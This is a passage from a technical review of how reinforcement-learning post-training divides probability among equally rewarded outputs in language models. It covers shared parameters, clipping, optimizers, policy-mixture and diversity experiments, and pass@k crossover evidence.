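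### Similarity can help or hurt the rarer output

The next table again uses three outputs with probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. Each logit is now a linear function of the output's features, and each feature vector has length 1. The outputs contribute 0.14, 0.07 and −0.21 to the update, as before, but each contribution also changes the logits of outputs with similar features.

| Similar pair (inner product 0.5) | Change in A's logit | Change in B's logit | Change in log-ratio |
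|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| A and B | 0.175 | 0.14 | 0.035 |
| B and C | 0.14 | −0.035 | 0.175 |
| A and C | 0.035 | 0.07 | −0.035 |

When A and B are similar, B gets part of A's reinforcement and the drift halves. When B resembles the common error C, training lowers B's logit even though B is correct. When A resembles C, B, the less likely output, catches up with A. The growth law is therefore only one contribution to the drift in a language model, and similarity between outputs can strengthen or reverse that contribution.

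Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, measured how similar the features that feed a model's final layer are across different prompts and responses. The average cosine similarity was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Even the smallest values were positive. Tomihari splits the kernel into two parts and proves that, when features never point in opposing directions, the part that depends directly on them raises the sampled token's log-probability more than any other token's, whatever the context. Through this part, rewarding a token in one solution also pushes up its log-probability in others.

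In the average update, positive rewards alone don't sharpen the distribution. If every token earned the same reward, the pushes from likely and unlikely tokens would cancel exactly, so sharpening must come from differences in reward or from sampling noise. Tomihari concludes that positive rewards do sharpen the distribution, because the model reinforces what it already tends to write. In Tomihari's experiment, GRPO did reduce the entropy of Pythia-2.8B's first token, but the reward model gave continuous scores, so some of that drop could reflect a preference for better responses.

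These similarities don't show whether a rare correct solution resembles a common correct one more than it resembles a common mistake. *TraPO* (2025) derives a version of the formula for whole responses to different questions. It assumes that the gradients of correct responses align with each other and are nearly orthogonal to those of incorrect responses. If that also held within a single prompt, reinforcing common correct outputs would readily make rare correct ones more likely too. But a wrong solution can differ from a right one by a single sign, while a correct solution that uses another method might have much less in common with either.

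### Semantic coupling between prompts

Training on one prompt also affects similar prompts. Fan, Han and colleagues call this semantic coupling in *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (2026). They argue that if training on one question favours a few correct solutions, the preference carries over to related questions, which lose their own alternatives.

Suppose that two prompts share the three logits of the running example, except that each prompt adds its own fixed offsets. The first prompt gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, so on its own it would raise the log-ratio of A to B at a rate of 0.07. The second gives them probabilities of 0.05, 0.45 and 0.5, and on its own would lower the log-ratio at a rate of 0.2. Because the logits are shared, the two effects add, and the log-ratio falls at a rate of 0.13 on both prompts. B gains on A on the first prompt, where it was behind,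 because it is far ahead on the second.

Sharing parameters across prompts also weakens a limit in the tabular law, where a prompt's log-ratios stop changing once the model always solves it. Such a prompt still contributes nothing to the update, but its log-ratios can keep changing as long as the model makes mistakes on related prompts.

Fan and colleagues go further and derive a condition for when coupling causes collapse. They start from the policy that would be optimal for one sampled group and calculate the smallest parameter change that produces the corresponding logits. They then compare how much this change raises two outputs on a related prompt, one that appeared in the group and one that didn't. Under simplifying assumptions, the ratio of a lower bound on the first increase to an upper bound on the second is:

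R = s(λ/ρ + G − 1) − 1

Here G is the group size, s is the sampled output's share of the total push, λ is an output's similarity to itself, and ρ is its similarity to other outputs. A ratio above 1 guarantees that the output in the group gains more. Fan and colleagues conclude that larger groups make the problem worse.

That holds if one output keeps the same share of the group as G grows. If all G outputs are different and get equal pushes, s is 1/G and R becomes (λ/ρ − 1)/G, which falls as the group grows. With λ/ρ at 10, R is about 1.1 for a group of 8 and 0.14 for a group of 64. Solutions sampled from a language model almost never match word for word, so the conclusion depends on treating many of them as the same output.

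Their direct evidence comes from a small softmax classifier with four labels: Cat, Dog, Persian and Siamese. They trained it only on Persian inputs for 500 steps, with a reward of 1 for either Cat or Persian. In every setting, the classifier ended up giving only one of the two correct labels. Which one depended on early sampling noise, and larger groups delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. These results agree with the analysis of sampled updates.

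The coupling test measured how often the classifier labelled Siamese inputs as Siamese. Accuracy fell during training, and it fell faster when the Siamese inputs were more like the Persian ones and when groups were larger. However, Siamese was a wrong answer on every training input, so training lowered its probability. The drop shows interference between similar inputs, which is a weaker result than showing that a preference among correct answers spreads from one prompt to another.

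The explanation is also inconsistent about the similarity ratio, λ/ρ. The main text says that the ratio rises as the inputs become more alike, which would raise R. In the appendix, however, the ratio is 1.38 for the most similar inputs, 1.57 for the middle setting and 1.72 for the least similar. With these values, the formula predicts the weakest collapse for the most similar inputs, but the experiment found the strongest collapse there. The derivation has a separate factor for similarity between prompts, but it cancels out of R.

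A simpler calculation fits the result. If each label has its own weight vector, a change in a label's logit on Persian inputs changes its logit on Siamese inputs by 72%, 64% and 58% as much in the three settings. A growing preference for Cat over Persian would carry over at the same percentages. Language models very likely show a similar effect because they share parameters across inputs, but Fan and colleagues tested remedies on Qwen3 models by measuring accuracy and did not measure how preferences spread.

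### Rare tokens get large gradients

Some research on language-model training seems to contradict the growth law. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) finds that unlikely tokens dominate updates. Nguyen and colleagues, who measure something different, say that likely tokens get larger updates.

In *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Li (2025) gives the logit updates for one sampled token. The sampled token's logit changes by the step size times its advantage times 1 − π, where π is the token's probability. Every other token's logit changes in the opposite direction, by the step size times the same advantage times that other token's probability. A rare token's logit therefore changes more each time the model samples it than a common token's does. Its probability still rises by less, because *Mid-Training with Self-Generated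 Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) shows that the change in a sampled token's probability contains a factor of that probability. The table applies both formulas to A and B, treated as single tokens, with a step size of 1.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being sampled | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Rise in its logit when sampled | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Rise in its probability when sampled (small-step estimate) | 0.16 | 0.09 |
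| Average change in its logit over all samples | 0.14 | 0.07 |

B gets a larger push each time it is sampled, but A is sampled twice as often. Averaging over every possible draw, including draws of the other outputs, gives the growth law's two-to-one difference in speed.

Yang and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions about the layers, the size of a single token's gradient at any layer of the network lies between two multiples of 1 − π. They then examined GRPO updates to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles, dividing tokens into four groups by probability. Updating only the tokens with a probability below 0.25 changed the probabilities of the most likely tokens more than updating those tokens directly did.

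In any single step, this interference from other tokens can easily outweigh a token's own reinforcement and hide the drift. Among tokens with a positive advantage and a probability above 0.75, slightly less than half became more likely after an update. In a table with exact gradients, every correct output's logit would have risen. Measuring rich-get-richer dynamics in a real model therefore requires looking at many steps.

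### Several steps per batch and clipping

Sampling from a language model takes a lot of compute, so training often takes several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the current policy differs from the one that generated the outputs. GRPO corrects for this by multiplying each token's advantage by the ratio of its current probability to its old one. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) gives the change in the sampled token's logit as the product of the learning rate, this ratio, the advantage, 1 − π and a clipping indicator, divided by the total number of tokens in the group.

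The clipping indicator is 0 or 1. With a typical limit of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by more than 20%, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by more than 20%. Clipping has no effect on the first step because the ratio is 1.

In the three-output example, clipping slightly weakens the drift. Suppose training takes many small steps on one very large batch until every output reaches its limit. A reaches its 20% limit first, and B then catches up a little. C continues to fall, which raises A's logit more than B's. At the end, Z is 0.44 and A is about 2.2 times as likely as B, compared with 2.3 times at the same Z without clipping.

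Clipping can favour the leader later in training. The upper limit of a 20% rise never affects a token with a probability above about 0.83, because such a rise would take it past 1. A token at 0.01 reaches its limit at 0.012. Some training methods therefore set a higher upper limit, which gives rare tokens more room to grow.

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) examines this in language models. After a small update, the variance of a token's probability ratio should be proportional to (1 − π)², where π is the token's probability, so unlikely tokens reach the clipping limits more often. The measured exponent was 1.90 ± 0.14, close to the predicted 2. In GRPO training of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, unlikely tokens produced much larger gradients than likely ones when the policy stayed close to the one that generated the batch. As the two policies moved apart, clipping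 removed most of the unlikely tokens' contributions and the likely tokens dominated.

The paper uses this reversal to explain why one research team, which took 16 updates per batch, improved training by focusing on uncertain tokens, while another, which took 2, improved it by limiting the influence of unlikely tokens. The same result suggests that taking many steps per batch would slow the recovery of a rare but correct method. This is an inference, since gradient sizes don't show whether the ratio between two correct methods changed.

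### Adaptive optimizers

Most language-model training uses AdamW, which divides each parameter's average gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. In a tabular policy with exact gradients, this would nearly remove the drift. A's gradient is twice B's, but it is divided by an estimate that is also about twice as large, so both logits rise at almost the same speed and the ratio of A's probability to B's stays close to two to one.

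Sampling noise restores part of the drift. If an output rarely appears in a group, its average gradient is proportional to its probability, while the typical size of its gradient is proportional to the square root of that probability. After the division, its logit moves at a speed proportional to that square root. If one output is twice as likely as another, its logit then rises about 1.4 times as fast, instead of twice as fast as under plain gradient ascent.

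Fan and colleagues found that their four-label classifier collapsed in fewer steps with either AdamW or momentum, which adds past gradients to the current one. With momentum, it collapsed within about 20 steps, whatever the group size. They attribute this to early sampling imbalances that the optimizer carries forward.

The result is consistent with the calculation because they involve different comparisons. With the common coefficient of 0.9, momentum eventually makes steps about ten times as large at the same learning rate, and AdamW can enlarge small gradients. Larger steps increase the effect of chance and shorten the whole run. An experiment to test whether an optimizer makes the final division of probability more lopsided would need to compare policies at the same success rate. It would also need to use a language model, because there AdamW rescales individual weights that each affect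 many outputs.

### Natural gradient with shared parameters

Natural gradient keeps equally rewarded outputs in fixed proportions only if the model can change their probabilities by the same factor. With shared parameters, the natural-gradient direction d solves a least-squares regression that fits ∇ln π(y)·d to each output's advantage, with squared errors weighted by the output's probability. A small step of size η changes ln π(y) by about η times the fitted value, so two outputs with the same advantage keep their ratio only if their fitted values are equal.

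For example, let the policy have one parameter θ, and let each logit be its starting value plus θ times a fixed feature. The probabilities again start at 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7.

| Features of A, B and C | Initial change in the log-ratio of A to B, per unit of step size | Final policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | Two thirds A, one third B |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.54 | A only |
| 1, 2, 0 | −0.64 | B only |

In the second row, A and B both have an advantage of 0.7, but the fitted values are 0.81 and 0.27. No value of θ can raise both outputs by the same factor. A model with one parameter has only one way to improve, so vanilla gradient follows the same path, and the two methods differ here only in speed.

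Natural gradient does keep the ratios fixed, in the limit of small steps, if the rewards are an exact linear function of the features. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same condition doesn't guarantee that vanilla gradient converges to the best output. In one example, three outputs have rewards of 12, 8 and 4 that two features reproduce exactly, yet vanilla gradient never converges to the best output from some starting points. Natural gradient would fit these rewards perfectly and reach the best output. In another example, no linear function of the features comes close to the rewards, but vanilla gradient still succeeds from every starting point. Lin, Mei and colleagues find that vanilla gradient's convergence depends on whether some linear function of the features puts the outputs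 in the right order. Their theorems assume that no two rewards are equal, so they don't determine how tied outputs would share the probability.

A language model has far more possible outputs than parameters, so an exact fit to all of them is unlikely. The regression also weights each output by its probability, so a poor fit to a rare correct solution adds almost nothing to the total error. Natural gradient's protection is therefore least reliable for rare correct solutions, which are also the ones that vanilla gradient reinforces least.

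## Language-model experiments with several equally valid answers

Shared parameters can strengthen, cancel or reverse the drift towards the likelier output, so we can't predict from theory alone how a language model will divide probability among equally rewarded answers. Experimenters can measure the division if they know the alternatives in advance, track how often the model chooses each one, and confirm that the answers earn the same reward, which has proved the hardest condition to meet.

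### Choosing between trained-in policies

Barzdukas and colleagues tested their ideas on language models that imitate a mixture of known policies. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small open model, on multiple-choice science questions, each labelled A or B. Half the example answers came from "Alice", who answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B. The other half came from "Bob", who does the opposite. Every answer starts with the name of the policy the model is following. After fine-tuning, the model used each name about half the time.

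They then ran GRPO on 480 questions labelled A, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and no reward for the name. Alice's share rose to nearly 100%, and accuracy under label B fell from 40% to zero because Alice refuses to answer questions with that label. When they trained on label B instead, Bob became dominant.

Alice and Bob didn't earn equal rewards, because one of them always refused. The result shows that reinforcement learning removes a failing policy, which is the less surprising half of the paper's proposition. Most of the paper's other runs have the same limitation. The table lists the main runs.

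| What distinguishes the policies | Winner's share before | Winner's share after | Did a rival earn the same reward? | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two names | about 50% | nearly 100% | No | 5 |
| Twenty names | roughly 5% | nearly 100% | Only on single prompts | 5 |
| Reasoning in English or Chinese | 42% | 97% | No | 3 |
| Cutoff year, trained on 2025 | about 15% | 81% | Yes, by design | 5 |
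| Cutoff year, then trained on 2026 | at most 19% | 96% | No | 5 |

The language run used Gemma 4 E4B, groups of four, and a KL penalty with β = 0.04. The other runs used Gemma 3 1B and groups of eight. Barzdukas and colleagues list no KL coefficient for them.

In the language run, most reasoning was in English at first, but under the label used for training, English reasoning led to refusals, so Chinese reasoning took over. The KL penalty could do little to prevent this because, at β = 0.04, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the odds of a correct answer against a refusal by e^25.

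In the run with twenty names, each name lists the three labels, out of six, under which that policy answers. Barzdukas and colleagues trained on labels A, D and F, and the policy called ADF won. Under any one of these labels, ten of the twenty policies answer correctly. If training had selected a name separately for each label, with the ten correct names equally likely to win, ADF would have won under all three about once in a thousand runs. The preference for a name must therefore carry over between labels, as it does when prompts share logits.

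### Do the policies themselves stay fixed?

In the toy model, training changes the policies' weights but not their behaviour. The language run provides a way to check this. After fine-tuning, the model was right 90% of the time when it reasoned in English under label A and 88% when it reasoned in Chinese under label B. If these rates stay fixed and the refusing policies never score, the share of Chinese reasoning predicts overall accuracy.

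| Stage and label | Share of Chinese reasoning | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning, A | 40% | 54% | 55% |
| Before reinforcement learning, B | 42% | 37% | 38% |
| After training on B, A | 95% | 5% | 11% |
| After training on B, B | 97% | 85% | 87% |

The predictions are a new calculation, and all of them lie within the reported variation between seeds. Another run, which used Gemma 3 4B and no labels, is consistent with them. In that run, Bob answered reading-comprehension questions and Alice answered science questions. Bob's accuracy on reading comprehension was 34.3% before reinforcement learning, and the model's overall accuracy after training on those questions was also 34.3%.

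Accuracy in the original Alice and Bob run rose only from 40% to 63%, although Alice's share doubled. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to their use of the model's single most likely answer to measure accuracy, which exaggerates small imbalances in the starting mixture. When they sampled answers normally in preliminary runs, accuracy doubled from 30% to 60%.

So the mixture describes these models well, partly because fine-tuning trained them to give short answers that start with a name, which commits the model to one policy. Ordinary solutions don't identify their method as clearly.

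### Two cutoffs that both answer correctly

One run closely resembles the three-output example. Barzdukas and colleagues labelled questions with years and trained three policies, called Cutoff-2024, Cutoff-2025 and Cutoff-2026. Each answers questions labelled up to its own year and refuses later ones. The three policies made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the fine-tuning data.

They then applied GRPO to 500 questions labelled 2025. Cutoff-2024 refuses these questions, while the other two policies answer them. Training therefore started with two correct policies in a ratio of about three to one, and with Cutoff-2024, which was much more common and always failed.

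Cutoff-2025 ended with 81%, which left at most 19% for Cutoff-2026, so Cutoff-2025 was at least 4.3 times as likely. If training had preserved their initial three-to-one ratio, Cutoff-2025 could not have exceeded 75%. A new calculation applies exact vanilla policy gradient to starting probabilities of 15% for Cutoff-2025, 5% for Cutoff-2026 and 80% for Cutoff-2024. When Cutoff-2025 reaches 81%, Cutoff-2026 has about 7% and Cutoff-2024 about 12%. The reported share is compatible with this calculation.

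The result slightly favors rich-get-richer. The starting ratio is taken from the fine-tuning data, which the model didn't match exactly. It gave Cutoff-2024 78% instead of 80%. If the other two actually started at 18% and 4%, Cutoff-2025 could also reach 81% with fixed proportions.

Another possible explanation is that the model answered less accurately as Cutoff-2026 because it had fewer training examples, so the reward favoured Cutoff-2025. The fine-tuning data had about 1,000 examples for Cutoff-2025 and about 340 for Cutoff-2026. A cleaner experiment would train the model equally on answering under both policies and vary only how often it picks each name.

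It is also somewhat unclear what the 81% measures. Barzdukas and colleagues say in the main text that they read the shares from the model's probabilities, but in the appendix they describe counting names in its most likely answers. The 78% figure fits the first description better, because a model that strongly preferred Cutoff-2024 would name it in almost every most-likely answer.

Next, they trained the same model on questions labelled 2026, which only Cutoff-2026 answers. Its share rose to 96%, so it could still regain any share it had lost in the previous stage when the reward favoured it.

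### Rewarding a group for variety

Picking an item from a list is a simpler task, and its valid answers are interchangeable. In *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues gave models ten lists of eight items and asked them to pick one item from each list, 100 times per list. From the list of planets, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 Instruct chose the same one all 100 times before further training.

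Ordinary GRPO scores each answer separately, so every item on the list would earn the same reward. Anschel and colleagues' variant, group-aware policy optimization or GAPO, makes the reward depend on the other answers in the group. An item on the list earns:

1 − (f − 1/L)

Here f is the item's share of the valid answers in the group and L is the length of the list. Any answer not on the list receives a reward of −1. Suppose the list has four items and the group contains three copies of one item for every copy of another. Each copy of the common item then receives 0.5, and each copy of the rarer one receives 1. The rest of the GRPO update stays the same.

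For a tabular softmax policy that gives only valid answers, we can calculate how this reward changes the growth law. With large groups, and before division by the standard deviation, the log-ratio of items i and j changes at the rate:

(π_i − π_j)(S − π_i − π_j)

S is the sum of the items' squared probabilities. It can't exceed the largest probability, so the most likely item always loses probability relative to the others. The gap between two rare items can still widen for a while. With probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, S is about 0.82, so the second item pulls further ahead of the third until the first has lost much of its lead.

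Anschel and colleagues trained 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models this way, with groups of 32 and no KL penalty. They tested the models on lists from different categories than the training lists. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far the answers were from an even split. It is 0 for an even split and about 0.50 for a model that always picks the same one of eight items.

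| Model | Divergence before | Divergence after | Distinct answers in 500 open-ended samples, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.09 | 29 | 112 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.43 | 0.06 | 24 | 147 |

A perfectly even sampler would score about 0.01 on 100 draws, so the trained models came close to an even split. On the list of planets, the share of the larger model's most common answer fell from 100% to 22%. The last two columns are averages for requests that give no list, such as "name a city". The increase in those columns shows that the trained models also spread their answers more on a different kind of task.

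They also tried supervised fine-tuning of the 7B model on every valid item in each list. The model's divergence fell to 0.19, but on open-ended requests it gave only 3 distinct answers in 500 samples.

Anschel and colleagues left out the most important comparison here, a model trained with ordinary GRPO on the same lists. Their results show that a group-level reward can undo extreme concentration, but not how GRPO would have divided probability among the answers. GRPO might have changed very little, because a model that already follows the instruction would rarely name anything off the list, and ordinary GRPO makes no update from a group without errors. The original concentration doesn't show GRPO's effect either, since pretraining or earlier fine-tuning could have caused it. Anschel and colleagues don't report how many seeds they used.

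### Solution formats from pretraining

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, trained models from scratch to know which solution formats the models had seen. They used three datasets of worked mathematics problems. TinyGSM solutions are Python functions that all have the same name, OpenMathInstruct1 solutions put code between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 solutions use ordinary language. A simple text search can therefore identify the format of almost any answer.

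They applied PPO to models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, using grade-school word problems and a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The default KL coefficient was 0.001. One format usually came to dominate the outputs within the first pass through the questions. The table shows three cases.

| Model and pretraining data | Starting shares | More accurate format at the start | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
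| 150M, TinyGSM and four passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | 28% TinyGSM, 62% OpenMathInstruct1 | Probably TinyGSM, as usual at this size | TinyGSM |
| 150M, TinyGSM and eight passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | Similar | TinyGSM | OpenMathInstruct1 |
| 1B, all three datasets | Ordinary language least common | TinyGSM | Ordinary language |

The more likely format won only in the second case. The first case fits easily with the growth law, because a small advantage in accuracy can offset a large disadvantage in frequency. By a new calculation that assumes the remaining 10% of answers are always wrong, TinyGSM would gain on OpenMathInstruct1 from the start if its success rate were about 9% higher in relative terms, for example 22% against 20%.

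Doubling the OpenMathInstruct1 data changed which format won but barely changed the starting shares, so those shares can't explain the new winner. The extra data may have made that format easier to improve. The second case still looks more like rich-get-richer than the first, since the common format beat a more accurate one and the model ended up less accurate than in the first case. Zhao and colleagues do not say how many seeds they ran, so the change could be due to chance, although the same two formats won when they repeated the experiments with GRPO.

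In the third case, neither frequency nor initial accuracy predicted which format would become dominant. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model had more capacity to solve problems correctly in ordinary language. If so, the format with the most room for improvement became dominant. The toy model can't represent this, because it keeps each component's success rate fixed.

The formats also differ in length. TinyGSM solutions, for instance, repeat the question inside the code. The original GRPO loss averages over the tokens in each answer, so each token in a short correct answer gets more weight than each token in a long one.

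When the KL penalty is small, even a slight difference in accuracy can hide any effect of the starting shares. Suppose training can change only the choice of format, and one format remains one percentage point more accurate than another. With β = 0.001, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the odds in favour of the better format by e^10, or about 22,000. With β = 0.01, the factor is only 2.7. This may be why PPO with the larger coefficient left some ordinary-language answers in the 150M model trained on all three datasets, while the default left almost none. GRPO with the larger coefficient still converged on TinyGSM, so the size of the penalty isn't the whole explanation.

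Zhao and colleagues also tried expert iteration, which samples 64 answers per question, removes duplicates and fine-tunes the model on the correct ones. It changed the mix of formats only slightly over three rounds. They think this is because each round restarted from the original model instead of building on the last. A single round should favour each format roughly in proportion to its success rate, so it would mildly favour the more accurate format and give common formats no extra advantage.

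### Traits that the reward ignores

One detail in *Echo Chamber* comes closer to a comparison between equally valid outputs. Zhao and colleagues trained a 150M model on TinyGSM alone, and its solutions used a mix of single and double quotation marks around the description at the top of each function. Python treats the two the same, but the model settled on one style during PPO.

The program that checked the answers did not favor either style. But if one style happened to accompany better solutions in the training data, reinforcing those solutions would also make that style more common.

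*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this effect in a toy GRPO simulation. The reward depends on an action's quality, not on a separate trait. The experiment varies how common the trait is at the start and how strongly it correlates with quality. The trait becomes more common when the correlation is positive and less common when it is negative, although the reward function stays the same.

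The simulation also reproduces the trait's trajectory using the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which sets the change in a trait's average equal to the covariance between the trait and the growth of whatever carries it. The calculation uses the growth that actually occurred, so the equation holds by definition. The close match therefore confirms that the calculation was done correctly but doesn't test a theory of GRPO. The dependence on the correlation is more useful, because it means that a trait left out of the reward is neutral only if answers with and without it succeed equally often.

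Even then, two accounts of training make different predictions. Geodesic expects the more common of two equally rewarded traits to widen its lead. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, predicts that a behaviour with almost no average advantage will stay at its starting frequency. In its formula, the logarithm of a behaviour's weight grows in proportion to the behaviour's frequency times its average advantage. The report calls this a replicator equation, but multiplying by frequency makes it the vanilla rule.

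The two predictions are compatible because they make different assumptions about failed answers. Geodesic's model assigns the failures to a third option. But a trait such as tone of voice can appear as often in failed answers as in correct ones. Its advantage is then zero, so exact updates to the choice of tone produce no drift, as in the earlier case of two methods with the same rate of arithmetic slips.

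The developer fitted the formula's learning constant on one completed run, then compared the predicted and actual reward gains in training aimed at different principles. This comparison tests behaviours that the reward favours and provides much less evidence about neutral ones.

As a direct test, Geodesic proposes fine-tuning models to show a task-irrelevant trait at different starting frequencies, then measuring its frequency after reinforcement learning. One suggested trait is calling bugs in code "goblins" while reasoning. A model might do this equally often in failed and successful attempts, and the growth law would then predict no average drift. An unchanged frequency would therefore not be evidence against rich-get-richer dynamics among solution methods. Testing those dynamics requires a common source of failures that shows neither alternative, such as Cutoff-2024 in the cutoff experiment.

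## What diversity measurements in reasoning training show

Ordinary solutions rarely name the method they use, so researchers often measure diversity indirectly. Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026), in *EliteReplay*, note that pass@k has become a common stand-in for diversity. After reinforcement learning, a model usually solves more problems on its first attempt, but with hundreds of attempts per problem, the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) often catches up or overtakes it. This crossover is the most cited evidence that training loses alternative solutions.

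### Pass@k after reinforcement learning

In 2025, Yue and colleagues drew attention to the pass@k crossover, in which the trained model leads at k = 1 and the base model leads by k = 256. They found it with six reinforcement-learning algorithms, according to *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026), a statistical re-examination of the evidence. Yue and colleagues concluded that training sharpens the base model's distribution without adding new abilities. Wu and colleagues took a similar view in *The Invisible Leash* (2025), which models training as a conservative reweighting of outputs that the base model can already produce.

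Nguyen and colleagues report typical results. They trained three models with GRPO on about 40,000 mathematics problems and tested them on four benchmarks. The table shows the percentages for one of these benchmarks, Minerva.

| Model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@256 before | Pass@256 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16.8 | 24.0 | 70.7 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 11.6 | 29.4 | 66.9 | 60.7 |
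| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 8.3 | 15.8 | 49.3 | 50.7 |

Pass@1 rose in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, but pass@k at the largest k fell in 10 of them. The biggest fall was from 48.2% to 25.3%, or about seven of 30 problems, for the Llama model on AIME 2025. The base model's pass@1 there was only 0.3%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. With that many attempts, some of the lost successes may have been lucky guesses.

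Yang tested whether such crossovers are statistically real. Estimates of pass@k at neighbouring values of k reuse the same samples, so separate error bars can't establish that two curves cross. Yang therefore compared both models on the same problems and counted a crossover only if a confidence band covering every k at once showed a gain at small k and a loss at larger k. The test covered nine public checkpoints, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Only one passed, and only narrowly, and none passed after correction for multiple tests.

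The token limit matters because an unfinished answer counts as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the base model behind DeepScaleR-1.5B left 30.6% of its answers unfinished, compared with 12.2% for the trained model. No crossover appeared at that limit. One appeared at 16,000 tokens but was unconfirmed, and one was confirmed at 32,000.

For a cleaner test, Yang sampled 128 answers to each of 1,060 new competition problems with the 32,000-token limit.

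| Trained model | Base pass@1 | Trained pass@1 | Change in pass@128 | Confirmed crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 0.60 | 0.68 | −0.020 | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | 0.60 | 0.72 | −0.021 | Yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 0.74 | 0.80 | +0.008 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 0.74 | 0.78 | −0.001 | No |

Yang also trained four GRPO models from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and sampled up to 4,096 answers per problem on 3,000 new problems. All four fell behind the base model at around k = 200. At k = 4,096 they trailed by 10 to 17 problems, although the confidence band for each gap includes zero. Only the run with groups of eight had a confirmed crossover, at a smaller k. The crossover occurs, but it is small in these tests and some trained models don't show it.

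### Pass@k does not depend on the within-correct distribution

On one problem, pass@k is 1 − (1 − Z)^k, which depends on the total probability Z of correct outputs but not on the distribution q among them. A benchmark score averages pass@k over problems, so it can fall only if Z falls on at least one problem.

Suppose a benchmark has two problems, each with two correct methods that start out equally likely. The table compares two possible results of training.

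| Policy | Z on problem 1 | Z on problem 2 | Split between methods | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.02 | 50:50 | 0.26 | 0.997 |
| Problem 2 gets harder, both methods survive | 0.99 | 0.001 | 50:50 | 0.50 | 0.613 |
| Both problems get easier, one method disappears | 0.90 | 0.05 | 100:0 | 0.48 | 1.000 |

In the second row, the crossover occurs even though the policy divides probability among correct methods as it did before. In the third row, pass@256 improves even though one method ends up with all the probability on correct methods.

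Dang and colleagues relate pass@k to how unevenly a model's accuracy is spread over problems. They prove that the average pass@k is at most:

1 − ((average error)² + variance of accuracy)^(k/2)

Average error is 1 minus the average pass@1. A model that solves some problems almost always and others almost never has high variance in pass@1 across problems, which lowers the ceiling on pass@k. For k = 2 the ceiling equals pass@k exactly, but for larger k it can fall while pass@k does not. The suggested explanation for uneven accuracy is that the model settles on a single guess for each problem, which may be right or wrong. That is also a loss of diversity, but in final answers, and it can happen on problems with only one correct method.

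Yang's results fit this description. With 128 samples per problem, pass@128 measures whether any sample was correct. The published figures imply that DeepScaleR failed on 33 problems that its base model had solved and solved 12 that its base model had not. For ProRL, the counts were 33 and 11. On the lost problems, nearly every sample finished normally, and a single wrong answer made up 51% to 58% of the samples.

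Chance accounts for some of these losses. If a model's true success rate on a problem is 1 in 128, a set of 128 samples contains no correct answer 37% of the time, even without training. But when Yang drew more samples from ProRL on 22 problems lost in an earlier test, 13 remained unsolved after 4,352 attempts.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also finds that losses concentrate on problems where the base model's correct solutions are rare. It argues that these solutions disappear because GRPO's groups seldom contain one to reinforce. This explanation applies even if each problem has only one correct method.

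### Evidence for transfer between problems

Concentrating on one method could still lower pass@k indirectly. If training makes the model mostly use substitution on problems where elimination would also work, the model may also favor substitution on a problem that only elimination can solve, and Z would fall there.

Nguyen and colleagues describe the most direct example. The Qwen2.5-Math models solve some problems by writing code and others in ordinary language. During GRPO training, the share of code solutions on Minerva fell steadily until ordinary language dominated. Ordinary language had been more accurate on the training problems, but code had been more accurate on Minerva, so performance dropped on the Minerva problems that the model had been solving with code. This supports the claim that a preference learned on training problems transfers to other problems. It doesn't show rich-get-richer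 dynamics, because ordinary language earned more reward in training.

The paper's broader evidence is a measure called interference. It is the average change in the log-probability of correct solutions sampled from an earlier checkpoint, measured between that checkpoint and a later one. A negative value means these solutions have become less likely. Across pairs of checkpoints, interference correlated strongly with the change in pass@128.

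The correlation is hard to interpret because interference combines two changes. On one problem, with Z′ and q′ for the later checkpoint, it works out as:

ln(Z′/Z) − KL(q‖q′)

The first term also determines how pass@k changes, so some correlation is built in. The second term lowers the measure whenever the division among correct solutions changes in any direction. If Z stays the same and two methods go from a two-to-one split to an even one, interference is about −0.06, even though diversity has increased. We therefore can't tell from the correlation whether concentration on one problem caused failures on another.

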